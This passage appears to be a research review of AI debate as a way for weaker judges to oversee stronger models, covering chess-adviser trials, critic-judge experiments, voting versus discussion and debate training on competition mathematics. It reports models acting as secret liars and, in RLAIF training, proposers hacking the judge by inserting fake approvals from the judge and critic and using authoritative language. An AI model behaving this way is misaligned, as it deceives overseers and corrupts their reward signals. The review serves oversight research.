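| Player's view of the advisers afterwards | 70% sure that a liar was the honest one | Identified both liars |

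Early in the first game, the liars mostly recommended good moves to earn trust. At move 21, the honest adviser supported an aggressive queen move. One liar objected that the queen might get trapped, and the player chose something safer. The liar had made up this danger, but a chess program later showed that it was real, so the lie may have saved the player from losing. Later in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position, and everyone else distrusted the idea. The player won anyway, partly because the computer made several simple mistakes. The liar who had warned about the queen had been holding back the real sabotage and never got a chance to try it.

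The player had concentrated on judging moves rather than advisers, which explains how he could win while trusting the wrong person. He found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of one. This is encouraging for debate, which also relies on judging being easier than answering.

In the second game, by contrast, the player lost, even though he could identify the liars by the end. At move 22 a liar encouraged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible mistake, but the player was worried about time and captured immediately, losing his queen. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who encouraged the capture had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once he knew, he picked out the other with 90% confidence.

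Two games can't show whether advice of this kind helps. The player, advisers and opponent all changed between the games, and neither player tried the same computer without advice. By Zane's estimates, the first player was about 400 points weaker than the computer and would have scored about 9% alone, so a single win could be luck. Ten games would be much more informative, since a player with a 9% chance in each would win four or more less than 1% of the time. At two and a half hours a game, testing just one player this way would take four people about 25 hours each, and Zane never got beyond the second game.

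### What the commenters objected to

Several readers questioned whether chess is a fair model of harder problems. With enough time, the advisers can settle a disagreement by playing out the moves, and then even a liar has to recommend good moves to win the argument. Zane wanted to forbid playing out moves, because nobody can try out a plan for a powerful AI system several times before choosing it. But an adviser who explains what happens after a capture is already playing out part of the game. Irving and colleagues also expected debate in Go to work this way, so the objection is mainly about questions where the argument never reaches a final score.

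Another reader pointed out that over a whole game, a player can learn which advisers are honest by watching how their earlier advice turned out, which makes the task too easy. Asking about one difficult move in each position would prevent this and produce more data per hour. Others wanted an opponent that sets traps, since a weak computer gives the lying advisers little help.

Zane saw the second player's confusion about chess notation and the shortage of time as distortions. A critic replied that people supervising advanced AI will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should prevent the resulting mistakes. The critic has a point if the aim is to learn whether debate can produce useful work, because a method that succeeds only with calm, well-prepared judges would be expensive to use.

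The most serious worry was the skill gap. The second player could not follow more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good suggestions. Either adviser can appeal to a principle, but the best move often depends on details that the player can't see.

### Debates about a single move

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried the single-move format by writing both sides' arguments for two chess positions. In the first, two imaginary AIs each recommended a move and replied to the other's criticism. At least three readers chose the weaker move, including one rated 2100, well above the level Willis had in mind. This is weak evidence against debate because the difference between the moves was small. But readers also said they could not check the longer sequences of moves. One initially favoured the better move,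 then abandoned it because its defender relied on a sequence too long to follow.

In the second position, readers could question both AIs, but the AIs did not answer each other. After questioning them at length, one reader thought there was a 75% chance that the deceptive AI was trustworthy and chose its move. This turned an advantage worth about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The deceptive AI had dismissed the other player's best reply to the move, and the reader never asked the honest AI about that reply. In a real debate, the honest AI could have raised it without being asked. The format was closer to two consultancies side by side, so the mistake is some evidence that debaters need to be able to respond to each other.

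### Attempts to automate the experiment

A reader of the first game suggested replacing all five participants with language models that have access to chess programs of different strengths. This would make it practical to run hundreds of games and let researchers vary the skill gap. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Chris Land later planned a version focused on single moves, sometimes with no liars, and warned that a strong opponent can make almost any human advice look deceptive.

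*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports the most similar automated experiment. A chess program picks out four possible moves, and four copies of one language model discuss them and vote. In some games, one copy secretly argues for a weak move. The liar did far more harm than a weak but honest player in its place. Warning the group about a possible liar helped when there was one, but led to worse play when there wasn't. When the researchers asked the same model to read complete discussions and find the liars, it missed most of them.

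The experiment also used an automatic search to improve the liar's instructions, and the improved liar did more damage to a group that had received no warning. Debate training could similarly make a dishonest debater better at misleading. But the four voters were equally strong, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weaker player can use advice from stronger ones.

### How ability affects debaters and judges

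Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how differences in ability between the two sides of a contest affect the outcome. In each of their games, a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that tries to evade it. They tested many pairs of models and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one.

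They expected skill at a game to stay flat at first, then rise in a straight line, then level off. If *g* is a model's general rating and *E* is its rating in the game, then

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at most *g*₁, because the model is not yet able to play properly
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at least *g*₂, because more ability no longer helps.

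The slope α measures how much general ability helps. If it is 0.5, a model that is 100 points better in general is 50 points better at the game. Where the data did not show both flat parts, the researchers fitted a simpler line.

They first checked this pattern on a version of Nim, an old counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever number the opponent adds, the first player can add enough to make five. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, levelling off once models found the winning strategy, though some weaker models didn't fit it well.

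In the Debate game, two debaters defend opposite answers for three rounds before a judge. The judge is the Guard and wins by choosing the correct answer. The debaters count as the Houdini, although one of them argues for the truth. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four collections: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions; QuALITY, which asks about long texts; and PrOntoQA, which tests logic. The judge could not see the texts the questions were about.

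On three of the collections, judges with higher general ratings chose correctly more often, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. On BoolQ, both were mostly flat. The flat line for debaters is what we might hope for, since a more capable model argues better for both the right and the wrong answer.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a weak model could supervise one whose general rating was 400 points higher. They allowed a chain in which the weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of every step succeeding. For Debate, that chance was 51.7%. The ordinary Elo formula gives 9% for a 400-point gap in ratings in the game itself. The estimate for Debate is higher because the gap here is in general ability, which had little effect on the debaters' ratings.

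A debate succeeds if the judge picks the correct one of two answers, which a judge choosing at random does half the time. Stronger debaters were hardly any harder to judge, so extra steps would mostly add chances to fail, and the 51.7% therefore probably describes a single debate. If so, the judge does barely better than chance. The estimates for the other games were lower (13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames), but a Guard acting at random almost never wins those. Debate's higher number therefore doesn't show that it is the better way to supervise a model.

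The estimate also goes beyond the data. The 13 models in the Debate game had general ratings spanning 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no judge faced debaters 400 points stronger. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far more capable. People may respond differently from model judges, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

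A more basic problem is that the researchers did not report how often each judge would have been right without a debate. A stronger judge may know more of the answers, especially on TruthfulQA, where a well-informed model can answer without help. So the rise in judges' ratings is compatible with debate helping a great deal or not at all.

The debaters were also told to persuade but not trained to. Engels and colleagues could not train many of the models because only the models' owners had access to the weights. If training taught the debaters to exploit a particular judge's errors, their flat line could start to rise.

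## Code, formal proofs and grid puzzles: debate without training

Engels and colleagues did not report how often their judges would have been right without a debate, but two studies from 2026 include that comparison. They use programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, so researchers can check every answer automatically. The proposer writes its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, and neither study trained debaters. One study measured how well judges recognise wrong answers, and the other measured how good the proposer's answers become when it keeps the ones that win the debate.

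### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired each of five debater models with a weaker judge from the same company. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, which has hidden tests for each problem. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

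The proposer writes a solution, and the critic, a second copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for two rounds, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution and nobody replies. The researchers also tested judges who saw only the solution, as they normally would in RLAIF.

They compared judges by macro-F1, because a judge can reach high accuracy by approving nearly everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves them all is right 75% of the time but never catches an error. F1 penalises this by combining two numbers. Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right, and recall is the share of the solutions of that kind that the judge identifies:

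F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. The judge who approves everything scores 0.86 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge who approves 65 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones scores 0.87 and 0.60, for a macro-F1 of 0.73. Macro-F1 rises by 0.30, while accuracy rises by only 5 points, from 75% to 80%.

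The table shows how often each model solves the problems alone, and how much macro-F1 the judge gains from debate compared with consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
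| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. For the larger Qwen pair, giving the judge a simpler prompt improved consultancy's results and reduced debate's lead to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate.

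A reader objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly balanced, even if that judge is guessing. The researchers then calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair, a judge who approved solutions at random but at the same rate as the real judge would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. Balance therefore explains about one point of debate's 14-point gain. In plain accuracy, the three successful pairs gained 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points, in the order of the table, which is less than in macro-F1 but still substantial.

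In these three pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result. On the two Qwen pairs, the researchers added a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended another solution. This made no significant difference for the larger pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

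Errors in the answer key can distort such comparisons. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another programming test, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked as wrong if they had seen a debate and 30% if they had seen only the solution. But many of those solutions were correct. One task describes a range of dates that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. The researchers had language models review all 1,140 tasks, and the models flagged 57% for unclear instructions, faulty tests or similar problems.

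### What the judges did with the criticism

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. The researchers read samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairs, it had done so in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, seemingly relying on the critic's opinion instead of doing its own work. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so this advantage alone was not enough.

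Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Both may simply reflect more capable models.

Judges who checked the critic's claims still depended on the critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the problems the critic got wrong were harder. But in all three successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer who only wanted labels could therefore ask the critic for a verdict and leave out the judge. That would be RLAIF with a stronger judge, and it would lose the safety benefit of not having to trust the critic.

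A better judge also reduces the need for a critic. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge read only the solution. Debate stayed at about 0.84, so its lead over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 points with the simpler prompt. The smaller judge still did slightly better with one critique from the large model (0.85) than the large model did alone (0.80). Both arrangements use the large model once to examine the solution.

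The speeches after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who needs labels could therefore stop after one critique. The experiment doesn't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training, where they might teach the models to argue better or expose weak objections.

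### A critic who may agree

In most debate experiments, the critic has to attack. Here, the critic first reasons about the solution and may then endorse it, and both debaters can see why it took that side. One debate researcher objected that this is a grader with extra steps rather than an adversarial debate, and that the adversarial case is the one that matters for supervising models nobody can trust. An honest critic is useful to any judge, so a harder test is whether the judge can cope with a critic that argues to win.

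The researchers replied that they deliberately chose a cooperative format. If the critic must attack and the consultant must defend whatever it is given, either may have to argue for something it would not endorse, which can make consultancy look worse than it is. They plan to train models in both the cooperative and the zero-sum format. In the cooperative format, the players would compete for reward when they disagree and get none when they agree, but both would be penalized for agreeing on a wrong solution. To apply that penalty without an answer key, a judge would have to catch an error that neither player had mentioned.

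The reply justifies the comparison with consultancy but does not answer the objection. These results are good evidence that a capable model's honest opinion helps a weaker judge, but weak evidence about debate as a contest, because nothing rewarded the critic for misleading the judge.

### Choosing among answers and critiques

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, required critics to attack and measured the proposer's accuracy. Its researchers used best-of-N as a substitute for training to avoid the cost. They tested debate on 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2), and mathematical statements from miniF2F to prove in Lean. They chose questions that the main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes got right but failed at least 40% of the time.

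For each question, the model writes many answers, then many critiques of each answer. The judge reads one answer with one critique and says yes or no. The score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". This invented example has two answers with three critiques each.

| Answer | Score without a critique | Scores with each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
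| B (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

A proposer who only has to please the judge picks B. An ordinary critic, who offers each of the three critiques with equal probability, lowers B's score to 0.63, and B still narrowly wins. A critic who always finds the most damaging critique lowers it to 0.10, and the proposer does better with A. The proposer therefore picks the answer that scores highest after the critic has chosen the critique that lowers its score most.

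The researchers could also set how hard each side tries. Suppose a pool of *N* answers runs from rank 1, the worst, to rank *N*, the best. If the proposer draws *n* answers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it ends up with the answer ranked *k* with probability

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below *k*. With 50 answers and 10 draws, the proposer picks the top answer about 18% of the time. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives the critic's chances of picking each answer. The researchers could therefore compare many levels of effort without generating new text.

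Each question had 50 answers, 50 critiques per answer and 20 rebuttals per critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the model. Generating this text once with Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500 per question, while judging it cost about $3. Generating it for all 28 questions would cost about $14,000 for a single debater. That covers mapping out the whole game, but a developer who wanted one critique of one answer would pay only for an extra call.

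### What the critic added

When the proposer on LiveCodeBench optimised its answers against the judge alone, the judge's scores rose and the proposer's accuracy fell. The proposer was reward hacking by selecting programs that looked right to the judge. Adding a critic lowered the scores and raised accuracy, and it also helped on Lean. On the grid puzzles, choosing answers by the judge's scores alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

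Adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on code and grids but lowered it on Lean. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing. A likely reason is that Arcadia's critic had to attack correct answers too, so the proposer had more false accusations to answer. The researchers had also switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, and the critic often announced several "flaws" and withdrew them before finding a real one, which could make the judge distrust it.

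To test whether debate helps only by producing more text, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest exchange of critique and rebuttal used, then had the judge choose among its answers. Debate still did better on code and grid puzzles, but longer thinking did better on Lean proofs.

The Lean result may be due more to the judge than to proofs in general. A critic might object that a proof relies on a theorem missing from Lean's library, and the proposer might insist that the theorem exists. Neither they nor the judge can look it up, though running Lean would settle the question in seconds. More thinking, by contrast, improves the proof directly. In practice, a developer would use the proof checker for proofs and the tests for programming problems, so the results on code and grids are better evidence of what a critic might add on tasks without such checks.

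Making the critic choose its most damaging critique had no measurable effect on the proposer's average accuracy, compared with a critic that simply followed its instructions. In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same critiques to find the harshest one added little, except on code when the proposer could also reply. As with the pixel images, much of the benefit came from averaging several noisy judgements.

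The experiment had so few questions that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic, and the researchers don't treat the result as conclusive. The effect also varied by question and was positive on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics were more likely to produce a numerical counterexample.

One of those critiques shows why success is hard to interpret. The task was to calculate how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting at the centre. The proposer guessed a formula from a single example. For the smallest two-armed star, this formula gives 6. One critic also worked out 6, found no counterexample and left the judge 59% in favour. Another claimed the true value was 4, and the judge's score fell to zero. The true value is 5. The first step always reaches one end. Each attempt to reach the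 other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted a wrong number as proof.

Best-of-N also has limits as a stand-in for training. It starts afresh on each question, whereas training could teach a model a trick that works on the judge on every question. The researchers regard success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. They repeated the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions and with other debaters and judges, and saw broadly the same pattern.

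### Discussion without a judge

Many more studies examine the other practice researchers call debate, in which models discuss a question without a judge. The models usually answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own for one or more rounds, and then take a majority vote. The obvious alternative is to skip the discussion and take a majority vote among a larger number of independent answers.

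Early reports of large gains from discussion relied on unfair comparisons. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated a well-known experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies of the model reached 83.0% after two rounds of discussion, slightly better than the 82.5% from a vote among three answers. But the discussion used nine responses, and a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

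More discussion could make results worse. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found that debate's results worsened as the budget grew, and that the answers became less varied with each round. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, while more participants raised it.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why discussion alone may not improve accuracy. Suppose five copies of a model each have a 60% chance of being right, and each moves towards the answers it reads from the others. Those answers are also right 60% of the time, so each copy's expected chance of being right stays at 60%. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. Voting does better because independent errors partly cancel. With two possible answers, a majority of five independent copies is right 68% of the time, and a majority of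 nine is right 73% of the time. Discussion can weaken this effect by making the copies repeat one another's errors.

The argument assumes that a model gives no more weight to good reasoning than to bad. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a proof that discussion can beat voting under different assumptions. Which result applies depends on whether models recognise better arguments.

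Current evidence mostly favours voting over debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models in more than 5,500 runs. They compared a three-round debate between three copies of a model with a vote among nine independent answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
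| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Only the difference on commonsense questions, where voting did better, is statistically significant. Discussion took 1.6 times as long as voting. It produced about the same amount of text but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the copies had to keep rereading one another's answers. Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange.

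Even when teams combined three different models, discussion scored one point lower than a vote among the same models. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long discussions sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model can read, which cut off part of the record without warning. Correcting this removed a 1.8-point disadvantage for discussion, so earlier studies with the same fault may have underrated discussion.

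Comparisons at equal token budgets give similar results. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting did at least as well as discussion, but that discussion beat a single model that thought for longer. The second result contradicts an earlier 2026 study by Tran and Kiela. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for discussion, made up of many gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models had to infer product details that a listing did not state, discussion scored 87.9% with ten calls to the model, against 86.7% for voting. But that comparison is by number of calls, not tokens, and the model has more text to read in each discussion call.

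Voting still leaves room for improvement. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models answered questions from six tests, and the majority was right 74.3% of the time. In another 10% of cases, only a minority gave the right answer. A critic that always recognised those answers would have raised accuracy to 84.3%, whereas a discussion that merely pulls everyone towards the majority would lose them.

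### Models trained to discuss

Training might teach models to tell a good argument from a popular one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, used RLVR for this. During training, a model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem. It then sees two that disagree, typically the most common answer and the runner-up, and writes a new one. The model is rewarded for each answer, original or new, that matches an answer key.

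After ordinary RLVR, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 54.2% on four mathematics tests by five-way vote, and a round of discussion lowered this to 53.6%. After the new training, the vote scored 56.7% and discussion raised it to 61.6%.

But the discussion used ten responses and the vote used only five. With a vote among 32 answers on three of the tests and four answers on the fourth, the same model scored 65.0%. This isn't a fair comparison either, because on most of the tests the vote used more responses than the discussion. A vote among ten would be fair, but none is reported. The training also raised the average accuracy of a single answer, given without discussion, from 52.7% to 56.3%. This may be more valuable to a developer, since users would get the improvement at no extra cost per question.

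Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained separate critics and rewarded them for correcting the models that answer first. Apart from a small bonus for brevity, a critic's learning signal is

2 × (*c* − *g*),

where *c* is 1 if the critic's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *g* is the share of first answers that were right. A critic who is right when all the others were wrong gets 2, and one who agrees with three right answers gets 0. The trained group of three answerers and three critics scored 41.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies in the same roles.

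That two-point gain is real but small. Removing the special learning signal lowered the score by 0.8 points, which could be chance. The method used about 34,000 tokens per question, compared with about 30,000 for the untrained copies, so the extra text probably explains little of the gain. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with voting that used the same number of tokens, and voting might have gained more.

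Discussion can also supply the reward for training a model. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes training a model, without an answer key, towards the answer that most of its copies give after a discussion. With one training algorithm, this beat training on a simple vote in all eight comparisons. With another, it did better in six, and there was no clear difference in the other two. Discussion may therefore be more useful for producing training data than for answering users' questions, although a model trained this way also learns any error that most of its copies share.

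### When to pay for a critic

If a developer can match answers automatically and the model's most common answer is usually right, drawing more samples is a better use of compute than debate, because the samples can all run at once and don't have to be reread. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, voting over more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A critic could help here if it can show what is wrong with the popular answer.

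Voting rarely works for programs and essays, so a judge usually has to choose among them. Sampling more answers can then make results worse, as happened on LiveCodeBench, because the proposer has more chances to produce an answer that fools the judge. Adding one critique per answer roughly doubles the number of calls, and on that benchmark it improved results, whereas doubling the number of answers did not. A critic helps most when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, errors can be shown briefly, such as with a failing input, and the judge can follow the demonstration. If a stronger judge is available at a similar price, the developer should try that first.

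More thinking is the better choice when the hard part is finding a solution rather than choosing one, as seems to be the case for the Lean proofs. When a program can check the work, neither a critic nor a vote is likely to be worth adding.

These costs are for answering or labelling one question at a time. A critic that is too expensive for everyday use could still be worth paying for in training, as long as it keeps its advantage once the models start to learn what wins.

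## Competition mathematics: training by debate against training on the judge alone

Two experiments from 2026 trained models by debate on competition mathematics, so they test whether a critic still helps once the models have learned what wins debates. Both compared training by debate with training on the judge's verdict alone (RLAIF) and training on an answer key (RLVR). The larger experiment, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most direct evidence so far on whether debate can compete with the methods developers already use.

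### The set-up at Google DeepMind

The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, relatively cheap Google model from 2025. The model they trained had already learned from worked examples but still had room to improve at mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

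The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The researchers trained the model on half of them and measured accuracy on the other half. They used the answer key as a reward only in the RLVR run.

The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution for the others to read. The critic also reasons privately, then writes a critique. The critique's limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic loses reward for exceeding it. The judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. In RLAIF, the judge sees no critique.

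Averaging eight verdicts gives a finer reward than a win or loss. If the verdicts are independent, it also reduces the random variation in the reward by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But averaging doesn't help if the same trick works on the judge every time.

### Accuracy at the peak

The table gives each method's highest accuracy on the test problems, pooled over its runs.

| Training method | Runs | Peak proposer accuracy |
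|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% |

Debate beat RLAIF by 2.11 points, and RLVR beat RLAIF by 4.67 points. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of what a developer loses by relying on this judge instead of an answer key.

That percentage is much less certain than the ranking, because it is one small difference divided by another. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if RLVR's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval (75.85%), but only 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its own (73.69%).

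Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. However, the runs within each group gave similar results, even though the four debate runs used different word limits or instructions for the critic.

### Why accuracy after the peak matters more

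RLAIF's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

To see whether reward hacking was the cause, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge approves *TP* correct solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* correct ones, then

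MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Later, the solutions are more persuasive but no more accurate, and the judge approves 72 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.92, while the MCC falls from 0.47 to 0.26. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 77%, so someone tracking accuracy alone would miss most of the problem.

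In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

This matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. They can only track the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. RLAIF could therefore achieve its 72.63% only if someone stopped training at the right moment, while stopping debate training late did little harm.

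A developer could pay experts to check some of the answers during training. With 1,000 checked answers, the margin of error at this level of accuracy is about 2.8 points either way, which is enough to notice a collapse but not to find the exact peak. Such checks are affordable for competition problems. They would cost far more for long research reports, and experts might disagree about which reports were right.

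### What the models learned without a critic

Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also added fake approvals from the judge or critic to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained these fake approvals by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

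One problem concerns a boss who adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 sets gives the correct answer, 704. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which also included imagined approval from the critic and the judge.

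The same thing happened in much smaller models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K against judges that could not see the answers. The table shows a model with half a billion parameters before and after 150 steps of training against three judges from the same family.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepts | Model's accuracy |
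|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

All three judges were larger than the model they supervised, so hacking doesn't require a weaker judge. It doesn't require tricks either. A somewhat larger model, trained against the 7-billion-parameter judge, correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

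Wang also trained models on the answer key to test whether the judge had caused the lack of progress. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, which it had not done with any judge. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judge can explain the falls in its accuracy but not its failure to improve.

A model may learn to exploit a judge's errors more easily than it learns mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained with RLVR did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. Gains in reward from the judge carried over to new problems more easily, probably because a way of persuading the judge works on nearly every problem, while a mathematical technique works on only some.

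Developers may be able to predict, before training, which of a judge's known flaws a model will exploit, using a method described in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026).

### Critics can exploit the judge too

Adding a critic did not solve the problem by itself. In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They expect debate training to normally produce this result unless the rules restrict the players.

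With word limits, the critic often worked as intended. In one problem, the proposer gave the minimum of an expression as about 15.86, when it is actually about 15.97. The critic pointed out that the proposer's value required an equation to have three real solutions when it had only one. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

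The critic also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as a failure to specify whether a number had to be real, and used more aggressive language when it had 150 words. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and they often did early in training. By the end they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack. Elasky and colleagues' judges benefited from critics who were free to agree, but this kind of reward would train critics not to agree.

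Kenton and colleagues mostly accept this, because users receive only the proposer's first answer, and the aim is for the proposer to learn to give answers that survive the critic's arguments. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to make the strongest case whether or not it is true.

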